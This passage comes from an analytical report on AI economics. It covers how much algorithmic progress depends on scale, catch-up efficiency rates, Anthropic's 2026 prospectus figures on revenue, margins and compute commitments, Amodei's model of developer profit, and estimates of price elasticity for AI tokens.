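| 10²¹ | $2,000 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1,300× |
| 10²³ | $200,000 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 7,900× |

A developer who spends $2 training a transformer gets a model that would have cost about $180 as an LSTM. For a $200,000 transformer, the equivalent LSTM would have cost about $1.6 billion. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the two architectures appear as straight lines that start close together and spread apart, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost ratio between them by about 2.4. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement. A scale-independent improvement would appear as a parallel line, because it would reduce the cost by the same factor at every scale.

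Gundlach and colleagues identify one other large change whose effect depends on scale, the switch from Kaplan's advice on balancing model size and data to Hoffmann's. Following Kaplan's advice wasted almost none of the computation in training runs of around 10²⁰ operations, but nearly nine-tenths of it at 2 × 10²³.

The original estimate of the total gain for 2012–2023 was 6,930-fold, with these two scale-dependent changes contributing about 2,700-fold. The revised estimate is 3,360-fold, with about 1,300-fold from the two changes. In both estimates, improvements that work equally well at all scales account for the remaining factor of only about 2.6.

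The totals are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the figures for 10²³ extend the curves by at least five powers of ten. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller can move the total from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even if the curves stay fixed at a measured point. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in all these variations.

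The share of the gain that depends on scale may be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Most of the 2.6-fold remainder, which they treat as independent of scale, comes from mixture-of-experts designs. They didn't test these designs and assumed a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with scale. The estimates differ in size, but if the gain does grow with scale, hardly any of the remainder is independent of it.

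Forethought also compares actual efficiency gains with those that would have occurred if training compute had stayed fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. They estimate that it would have risen 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, mostly because of the one-time switch to the transformer. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas therefore came from the transformer's advantage increasing with scale.

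Good training methods for small compute budgets may still exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that scaling up may have led developers to find methods that work well at large scale. If their compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for ways to get better results from small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

### The best models and the smallest adequate ones

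The retraining experiments use tiny models and measure loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 released models instead, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The models date from October 2022 to March 2025. They fitted this equation:

**logit(score) = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model**

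The period term captures methods that spread across the industry, the developer term captures advantages that one company keeps from model to model, and the model term captures the rest. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logit, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Mertens and colleagues then used the equation to explain the rise in the best score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and the fall in the compute needed for a score of about 15% above guessing, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

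| Contribution to the change in logit | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared technical progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Below the frontier, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute among major developers, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

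These results depend on some weak data. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the analysis uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 but would still be the largest. Compute also remained the largest contributor when the analysis left out all models with such estimates.

The 50-fold fall has a different problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning and distilling a larger model, but the model's compute figure, about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, so it appears to leave out the larger model's training. If so, part of the 50-fold saving is compute that was used but not counted.

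The equation assumes that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. But by Gundlach and colleagues' curves, 100,000 times more compute removes 66% of a transformer's reducible loss and only 54% of an LSTM's. Almost all the models in the regression are transformers, so the compute term includes the benefit of a design that gains more from added compute. The finding that compute drove the frontier therefore overlaps with the finding that the transformer did.

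The regression also excludes reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. Most frontier models have since been reasoning models, so the 80–90% figure probably describes the period before 2025 better than the present.

### How fast the followers catch up

The 50-fold and 8,000-fold figures measure catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match a score that some model has already reached. Catch-up progress is much easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because measuring the latter requires knowing how well last year's methods would have done with this year's compute.

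Epoch AI's review lists estimates of how fast this kind of efficiency improves. Most are between 3- and 20-fold a year, and their error ranges together run from about 1.1- to 300-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and helped produce the 22,000-fold estimate, guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2- to 50-fold.

A common method is to choose a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line. The line starts at the first model to reach the score, so if that model used much more compute than necessary, the compute required appears to fall much faster than it really did. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came out about a month before GPT-5, performed about as well and used roughly five times the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

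One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score fell. Across score levels, the median estimate was 16-fold a year and the weighted average was 57-fold, but the estimate for one level was 30,000-fold. A critic argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both models lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

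A few inefficient models inflate the average and produce the extreme values, but they don't explain the median. The median also leaves out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, and it includes a reasoning model's higher score as a training gain even when it came from longer answers. A figure of 16-fold a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of how quickly a follower can match an old score, but it would be a bad estimate of how much the best model improves through better methods alone.

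### Five kinds of algorithmic progress

Part of the disagreement is about what people include in "algorithmic progress". In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides it into five categories:

1. Improvements to the core learning method, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's advice, Byrnes puts their total effect since 2018 at no more than about tenfold, or some 30% a year.
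2. Methods that make long contexts practical, which Byrnes considers important but can't quantify.
3. Optimisations for particular hardware, which have a ceiling.
4. Better data, including expert-written examples and the outputs of other models.
5. Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as reinforcement learning, long reasoning, images and tools.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning methods 5-fold, optimisations 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit, so the match shows only that the classification is consistent with the example.

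Commenters objected to several parts of it. One listed more than a dozen recent methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon, which the commenter credited with a twofold gain. A member of the Gundlach team replied that the paper was meant to explain progress from 2012 to mid-2023, and that these methods came later. The reply is fair, but it means the 2.6-fold remainder is weak evidence of how much developers have gained since then.

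The same commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense using about a tenth of the compute, for no reason apparent in its paper. Byrnes answered that Gopher had been trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Since Gopher was the older model, better data seems at least as likely an explanation as better algorithms.

Another commenter rejected the distinction between data and algorithms, arguing that better algorithms produce synthetic data, and that practice problems for reinforcement learning are useless until someone invents a training method that uses them. When data and an algorithm only work together, there's no correct way to split the credit between them.

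### Better data and better models, tested separately

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued that data had mattered far more than new methods. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs vastly better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. For ordinary training text, an experiment can separate the two effects. Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on both old and new data with the same compute, and expected the data to make the larger difference.

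For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations from scratch, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

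Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, gains can add up well in scores without multiplying well in compute, and some of the difference between 44-fold and 15-fold may be noise.

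Millidge wins the bet at this scale, but the result may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and it needs so much text that strict filtering would force its developer to repeat the same material many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until not filtering worked best.

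The experiment may also understate the benefit of the model recipes. Patel and Han think the recipes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, since they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations are probably too small to show much of that benefit, although the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one of the datasets even at this scale.

### Which innovations do what

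An innovation extends capability if the developer of the best model could use it to train a better one on the same training budget, and mainly cuts cost if it would only make existing performance cheaper.

| Main effect | Innovation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts cost | Speculative decoding | More tokens per pass, with the same probabilities for every answer |
| Cuts cost | Distillation from a larger model | Better small models, but no saving when the teacher's training counts |
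| Extends capability | Methods that keep large runs stable | Little saving in small experiments, but fewer failures in large runs |
| Does both | The transformer | A 6-fold saving at 10¹⁵ operations, and probably thousands-fold at 10²³ |
| Does both | Compressed attention | A far smaller cache, and usable contexts of a million tokens |

The claims in the first two rows are fairly secure, except that cheaper text generation indirectly helps train the next model. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach existing capabilities with less compute but doesn't make higher ones possible.

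Stability methods are harder to document because developers rarely publish failed runs. Gundlach and colleagues report that several normalization and scheduling changes saved little computation but made training much more reliable. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss, using a version of Muon with an added safeguard. This suggests that the method helped, but there was no comparison run to show how much worse the model would have been without it.

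A developer can use the transformer's saving either to match an old model more cheaply or to train a better one for the same money. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the second use brings larger gains as budgets rise. Epoch AI argues that such innovations favour the companies with the most computing capacity, which makes it harder for poorer rivals to catch up through better methods.

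Reinforcement learning is the most disputed case. Byrnes lists it among the changes that can't be described as efficiency gains. A commenter disagreed, because a small model with this training matches a larger one without it, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. But the same commenter says that reinforcement learning made advanced mathematics and tool use possible, which were far beyond GPT-4. An efficiency figure makes sense only if the older method could have reached the same result at an affordable price. On the hardest tasks it apparently couldn't, so reinforcement learning belongs mainly with the methods that extend capability, though it also makes easier tasks cheaper.

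No one has measured the gain from reinforcement learning at different levels of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer, so it is unknown whether the gain grows with scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward to learn from, and small models stop improving earlier than large ones. Reinforcement learning has worked on models with 7 billion parameters, so if there is a minimum model size, it is well below the size of frontier models.

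Much of the dispute about data goes away once filtering is separated from new material. Filtering existing web text saves a lot of computation in small models and perhaps none in the largest, so it mainly cuts costs. Expert-written solutions and simulated workplaces for agents teach skills that web text barely covers. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on such data, which Byrnes takes as a sign that it improves their best models. This spending is only indirect evidence, because companies can overspend. Millidge also attributes the gains to developers aiming the data at the tasks they test, so some of the improvement may be limited to benchmarks.

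## Company accounts of spending and margins

Company accounts record what developers actually spend and what they earn from it, whereas experiments measure what a method saves. Until recently, outsiders had only leaks and estimates of these figures. In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, and in November it added third-quarter results.

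### Anthropic's revenue and computing bill

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The dollar figures in the first three rows come from the prospectus, and the last two rows are the outlet's estimates.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
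| Total computing bill | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Part of the bill spent on serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue left after serving | 12% | 85% |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Research, training and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion, about half of compute | $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of compute |

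Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Anthropic runs its computing capacity as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much goes to each use. Tom's Hardware therefore took total computing costs, subtracted the cost of serving customers and the maximum possible cost of free access, and treated the rest as research, training and internal use. Some of that remainder is ordinary inference, such as Claude's work on Anthropic's own code. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to that code in September.

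Anthropic's gross margin improved much faster than the company had planned. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* puts the margin at minus 94% in 2024 and the target at 77% by 2028. In the same plan, Anthropic projected revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026, which it passed in six months.

In 2025 the newsletter Where's Your Ed At argued that every generative AI company was unprofitable, including those that build the models. That was true of Anthropic, whose operating loss for the year exceeded $8 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million, but MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that this was its only profitable quarter in seven. (The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion. Most of it was an accounting charge that arose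 because Anthropic's own valuation had gone up.)

### Scarcity and partner fees

An 85% margin could reflect high prices as well as low running costs for Claude. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A seller with more customers than capacity has little reason to lower its price towards its cost. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links this rise to having bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so the cost was already set when demand surged. More efficient serving, busier chips and a larger mark-up would all raise this ratio.

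The cost of serving also leaves out the fees Anthropic pays its partners. Businesses can buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee. These sales made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue. Anthropic records the fee under sales and marketing, which rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion in a year, mostly because of partner fees, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. After these costs, Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar.

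Part of the fee may be a serving cost, because a cloud company that runs Claude for its own customers supplies the chips. If so, the true margin is between 66% and 85%. Including free access would make less difference, lowering the 85% only to 81% even at the highest estimate.

### Experiments, final training runs and inference

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so figures for its spending come from leaks and outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI calculated this split by combining press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs with its own estimates of the cost of training each model.

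Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, four times the previous year's, which implies about $2.1 billion in 2024. Epoch AI projects about $9 billion for research compute in 2025. These figures put inference at roughly 30% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and 48% in 2025. They come from different sources, but the 2025 total of $17.4 billion is plausible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

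Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, with paying customers' share of its compute falling from 44% to 27%. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts the usual split at 50% for research, 10% for developing released models and 40% for inference. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel estimates that pretraining Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts of computing capacity for about two months. Anthropic had gigawatts of capacity at the time. Coordinating more chips on a single run is difficult, and generating more attempts in reinforcement learning doesn't always improve the model.

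Epoch AI concludes from its estimate of OpenAI's spending that if a developer spends most of its money finding out what works, a follower who learns the results can avoid much of that cost. This bears on how long a developer can expect to profit from a new model.

### Amodei's model of profit

Dario Amodei described a simple model of the industry's finances in Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026. The numbers are illustrative:

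1. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, which it has to order a year or two ahead.
2. It uses half of the compute to serve customers. Each dollar of this brings in three dollars, so revenue is $150 billion.
3. It uses the other half for research and training.
4. Subtracting the $100 billion bill from revenue leaves a profit of $50 billion.

The gross margin here is 67%, because serving takes $50 billion of the $150 billion in revenue. The developer makes a profit as long as the share of its compute used for research is smaller than the gross margin. It could raise that share from 50% to 67% before the profit disappeared.

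In practice, demand determines much of the split. The developer has already paid for the compute, and whatever customers don't use is available for research:

| Demand | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| As expected | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
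| Higher than expected | $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

So Amodei thinks a profit mainly means that the developer underestimated demand, and a loss that it overestimated it.

Patel asked why a developer that expects rapid progress wouldn't put more into research and make no profit. Amodei answered that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of research compute brings about the same improvement. Doubling it from $5 billion to $10 billion means giving up $15 billion of revenue, while doubling it from $50 billion to $100 billion means giving up all $150 billion. The early doublings are well worth the lost revenue but the last is ruinous, so a developer spends a large share on research but not everything. Amodei's own example is raising research's share from 50% to 70%, which multiplies research compute by only 1.4. The extra $20 billion might be better spent on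 serving customers or hiring engineers.

The best share depends on how much more customers will pay for a better model. Suppose the revenue from each unit of inference compute is proportional to research compute raised to a power k. If research takes a share r of a fixed budget, then:

**revenue ∝ (1 − r) × r^k, which is highest when r = k / (1 + k)**

If doubling research compute doubles what each unit of inference earns, k is 1 and the best share for research is half. If doubling it adds only 41%, k is 0.5 and the best share is a third. The best share doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so a developer whose budget triples should also triple its research spending, despite diminishing returns. The formula assumes research raises earnings immediately and customers will buy all the inference on offer. Amodei didn't estimate k, and his 50% is a round number.

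Amodei also used a simple example to explain how a company can lose money even though each of its models is profitable. A developer spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its lifetime it makes $2 billion. But that same year the developer spends $10 billion on training its successor, so the company loses $7 billion. If every figure then grows tenfold, the successor makes $20 billion and the company loses $70 billion. With these margins, the company breaks even when each model costs three times as much to train as the last, and loses money if training costs rise faster than that.

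### How well the model fits

Amodei's rule can be compared with three sets of results. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss come from a leaked audited statement that Cape Fear Advisors describe in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's compute figures are the estimates above.

| | Gross margin | Compute not serving paying customers | Revenue minus compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 12% | 56% | −$1.2 billion | −$2.1 billion |
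| OpenAI, 2025 | 33% | about 52% | about −$4 billion | −$20.9 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | 73% | +$7.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |

The rule correctly predicts losses in the first two cases. In the third, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill, but partner fees, staff and other costs used up the difference. The rule leaves out these costs, which for OpenAI came to around $17 billion in 2025, nearly as much as it spent on compute.

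The third quarter of 2026 fits Amodei's model less well. In the model, a company makes a higher profit when demand exceeds the capacity it ordered. Demand exceeded Anthropic's ordered capacity that quarter, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic met some of the demand with $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, half of its compute bill for the quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. Anthropic also recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

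Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. Expensive short-term contracts explain part of the fall. Shifting compute from customers to research would also lower the ratio, and Dylan Patel thinks this was happening. He also says SpaceX has sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, compared with a usual price of $10 million to $15 million. Some of the growth in spending is therefore due to higher prices rather than more computation.

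### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel objected that a developer can't treat training the next model as optional. He argued that a developer that stopped training would profit for two months and then lose its margin, because it would no longer have the best model.

Epoch AI found that running GPT-5 probably earned OpenAI a decent gross margin but left it with an operating margin close to zero. According to the study, which cobazpost (2026) reposted, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, too soon for OpenAI to recover its research costs. Epoch AI compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly.

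Amodei replied that entry costs are so high that only three or four companies will compete, as in cloud computing, and that their models will differ enough to keep margins above zero. He expects profits to become steadier once training budgets stop growing so fast. Anthropic's recent pricing somewhat supports his view. The company says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only about 5% of second-quarter revenue.

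Anthropic kept its margins while releasing better models, so its results don't show what would happen to those margins if it stopped. The price records support Patel's view, since the price of a newly reached score falls by about two-thirds in the first quarter. Amodei's argument is stronger if all the leading developers slow down together, because each would then keep its position for longer. For a single developer, much of the spending on the next model is a cost of staying in business. The operating result, which includes that spending, is therefore a better guide to profitability than the gross margin.

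### Capital spending by the largest technology companies

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity, so much of the cost of building it appears as capital spending in other companies' accounts. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion during the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. By October, the plans had grown to about $220 billion for Amazon, $205 billion for Alphabet and $145 billion for Meta, and Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Dylan Patel puts the worldwide total for 2026 at a little over $1 trillion.

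Commitments for later years are larger still. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reports Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The count includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Only part of this money goes towards frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta, for example, use many of their chips to serve cloud customers and recommend content. Adding Anthropic's commitments to these totals would also count some spending twice, because when Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, both companies report spending on the same chips.

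### What pays for the increase

In 2026 margins could cover much of the growth in research spending. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its serving costs by $13.9 billion in the first half, more than twice the estimated $5.9 billion it spent on compute for research, training and internal use. As Dylan Patel describes the incentive, a developer that can turn $10 of inference capacity into $50 of revenue can put the profit into training. In the first half of 2025, however, the margin was only $0.14 billion and research compute cost $1.2 billion. Anthropic's compute bill tripled that year to $7.3 billion, on revenue of $4.6 billion, so reinvested margins can't have paid for the increase.

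Investor funding has been particularly important for OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Anthropic has used surprisingly little of what it raised. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that by the end of September 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. That reserve probably matters most because it makes suppliers willing to sign long contracts. Lenders also help finance the chips Anthropic uses. In one arrangement, a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October.

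Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that public investors will want growing profits, so total customer spending has to keep rising. Whether spending keeps rising depends on how buyers respond to cheaper and better models.

Long ordering times explain why spending keeps rising for years after a company decides to buy computing capacity, though not why it made that decision. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. With leases and later contracts, the total reached $895.4 billion by early November. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, so Anthropic's compute bill will rise sharply whatever its next models can do.

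Fear of falling behind is one plausible motive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed Anthropic's prospectus in detail, reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research. This is weak evidence on its own, because companies list many dangers in a prospectus for legal reasons. But the fear is reasonable, because leading models don't stay ahead for long. Epoch AI argues that a fixed level of capability gives little lasting advantage, since open models catch up in less than a year.

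A developer might also divert compute from paying customers because it expects much larger profits later. Dylan Patel predicts that developers will do this more as each unit of inference becomes more profitable, because they think more advanced AI will be worth more than the revenue they give up. The figures in a developer's accounts would be the same whether it acted from fear of rivals or hope of future profit.

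### The case that this is overinvestment

Amodei has described how buying too much compute could bankrupt Anthropic. At the start of 2026, the company's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, he said. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. Amodei therefore orders less compute than the trend implies and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away.

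Anthropic's revenue still has to grow a lot to cover its orders. It owes $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Of that, $69.8 billion is due by September 2027, and the rest averages about $116 billion a year. Revenue at the third quarter's pace is $68 billion a year. Compute cost 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. To keep that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $205 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

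Steady revenue growth of 10% a quarter would be just enough. At 5% a quarter, revenue would average about $118 billion, and existing commitments would take nearly all of it. Both rates look low compared with Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter, but that was down from 144% the quarter before. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tools is close to saturation.

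Anthropic's revenue may also be insecure. Five customers provide about a quarter of it, and nearly half comes through three cloud companies that sell competing models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and rent it chips, so some of their money returns to them as payment for compute. Critics call these deals circular, and a fall in confidence could hit Anthropic's funding, suppliers and sales channels together. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including rival developers who train models on Claude's answers, which helps them catch up.

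So far, however, the evidence points to a shortage of compute. Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term capacity in September 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if its existing chips were idle. Either side can also cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Most of Anthropic's other large contracts can't be cancelled this way, and it owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity.

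The industry could overinvest even if each company's plan made sense on its own. When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion, Dwarkesh Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Several developers may each order enough capacity to serve the same future customers, and if one of them wins most of those customers, the others will still have to pay for their chips.

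## Market data on demand for better and cheaper models

Developers have ordered computing capacity years ahead, and to pay for it they need customers to spend more in total even as each answer gets cheaper. Total spending depends on how much more AI customers buy when the price falls and how much extra they will pay for a better model.

### When a lower price raises spending

Spending is price multiplied by quantity. If the price of a token halves and customers use three times as many tokens, spending rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If they use only 1.5 times as many, spending falls by a quarter.

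Economists summarise this response in the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, then:

**new spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − ε)**

A price cut raises spending only if ε is greater than one. Tripled use after a halved price corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.6. Small differences around one matter less than they may seem to, even after a tenfold fall in price:

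| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.15× | 0.11× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.11 | 13× | 1.3× |
| 1.6 | 40× | 4× |

When spending rises after prices fall, commentators often call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. Epoch AI warns against relying on the analogy. Using water more efficiently has often led people to use more of it, but cars with better fuel economy have mostly just saved their drivers money.

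### AI as a substitute for other spending

Epoch AI bases its own argument on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, AI's share of all spending rises as AI gets cheaper. For example, if it is 1.5 and the relative price of AI halves, buyers use 2.8 times as much AI relative to everything else, and the ratio of AI spending to other spending rises 1.4-fold. If it is 0.5, the same price cut lowers that ratio by about 30%.

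The price elasticity of demand for AI depends on what AI can do. If a model can only draft an employee's emails, demand for it soon stops growing, however cheap it gets, because the employee has only so many emails to write. If it can do the employee's whole job, employers can also spend on it the money that now goes to wages.

Epoch AI adds that methods which improve the best models also make large training runs more rewarding, so developers spend more on them.

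The history of computing partly supports the argument. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000. That share shrank after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% when Epoch AI wrote. Computing seems to have changed from a substitute into a complement as its markets became saturated. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this change if it can replace workers, because wages make up about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the share of computing hardware.

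Epoch AI also points out that investment in AI computing grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved, so greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce spending. But investors may have spent more because they expected better models, and might have done so even without the savings.

### Estimates from model marketplaces

Direct estimates of elasticity come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (2026) compared OpenRouter's models and found that those priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more, an elasticity of about 0.06. This estimate is probably much too low, because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price.

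Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided most of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. They adjusted for speed, context length, each model's daily popularity and each host's usual popularity. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, compared with 0.55 without the adjustments for model and host.

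The elasticity of 1.11 is for a single host, so it implies only that spending on that host's tokens rises slightly when the host cuts its price. Suppose a host cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 more tokens for every 100 it sold before. If eight of those 11 come from customers of rival hosts, only three are new demand. When every host cuts its price at once, only the new demand remains. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the elasticity of the whole market is well below 1.11, so cheaper tokens probably reduce total spending in the short run.

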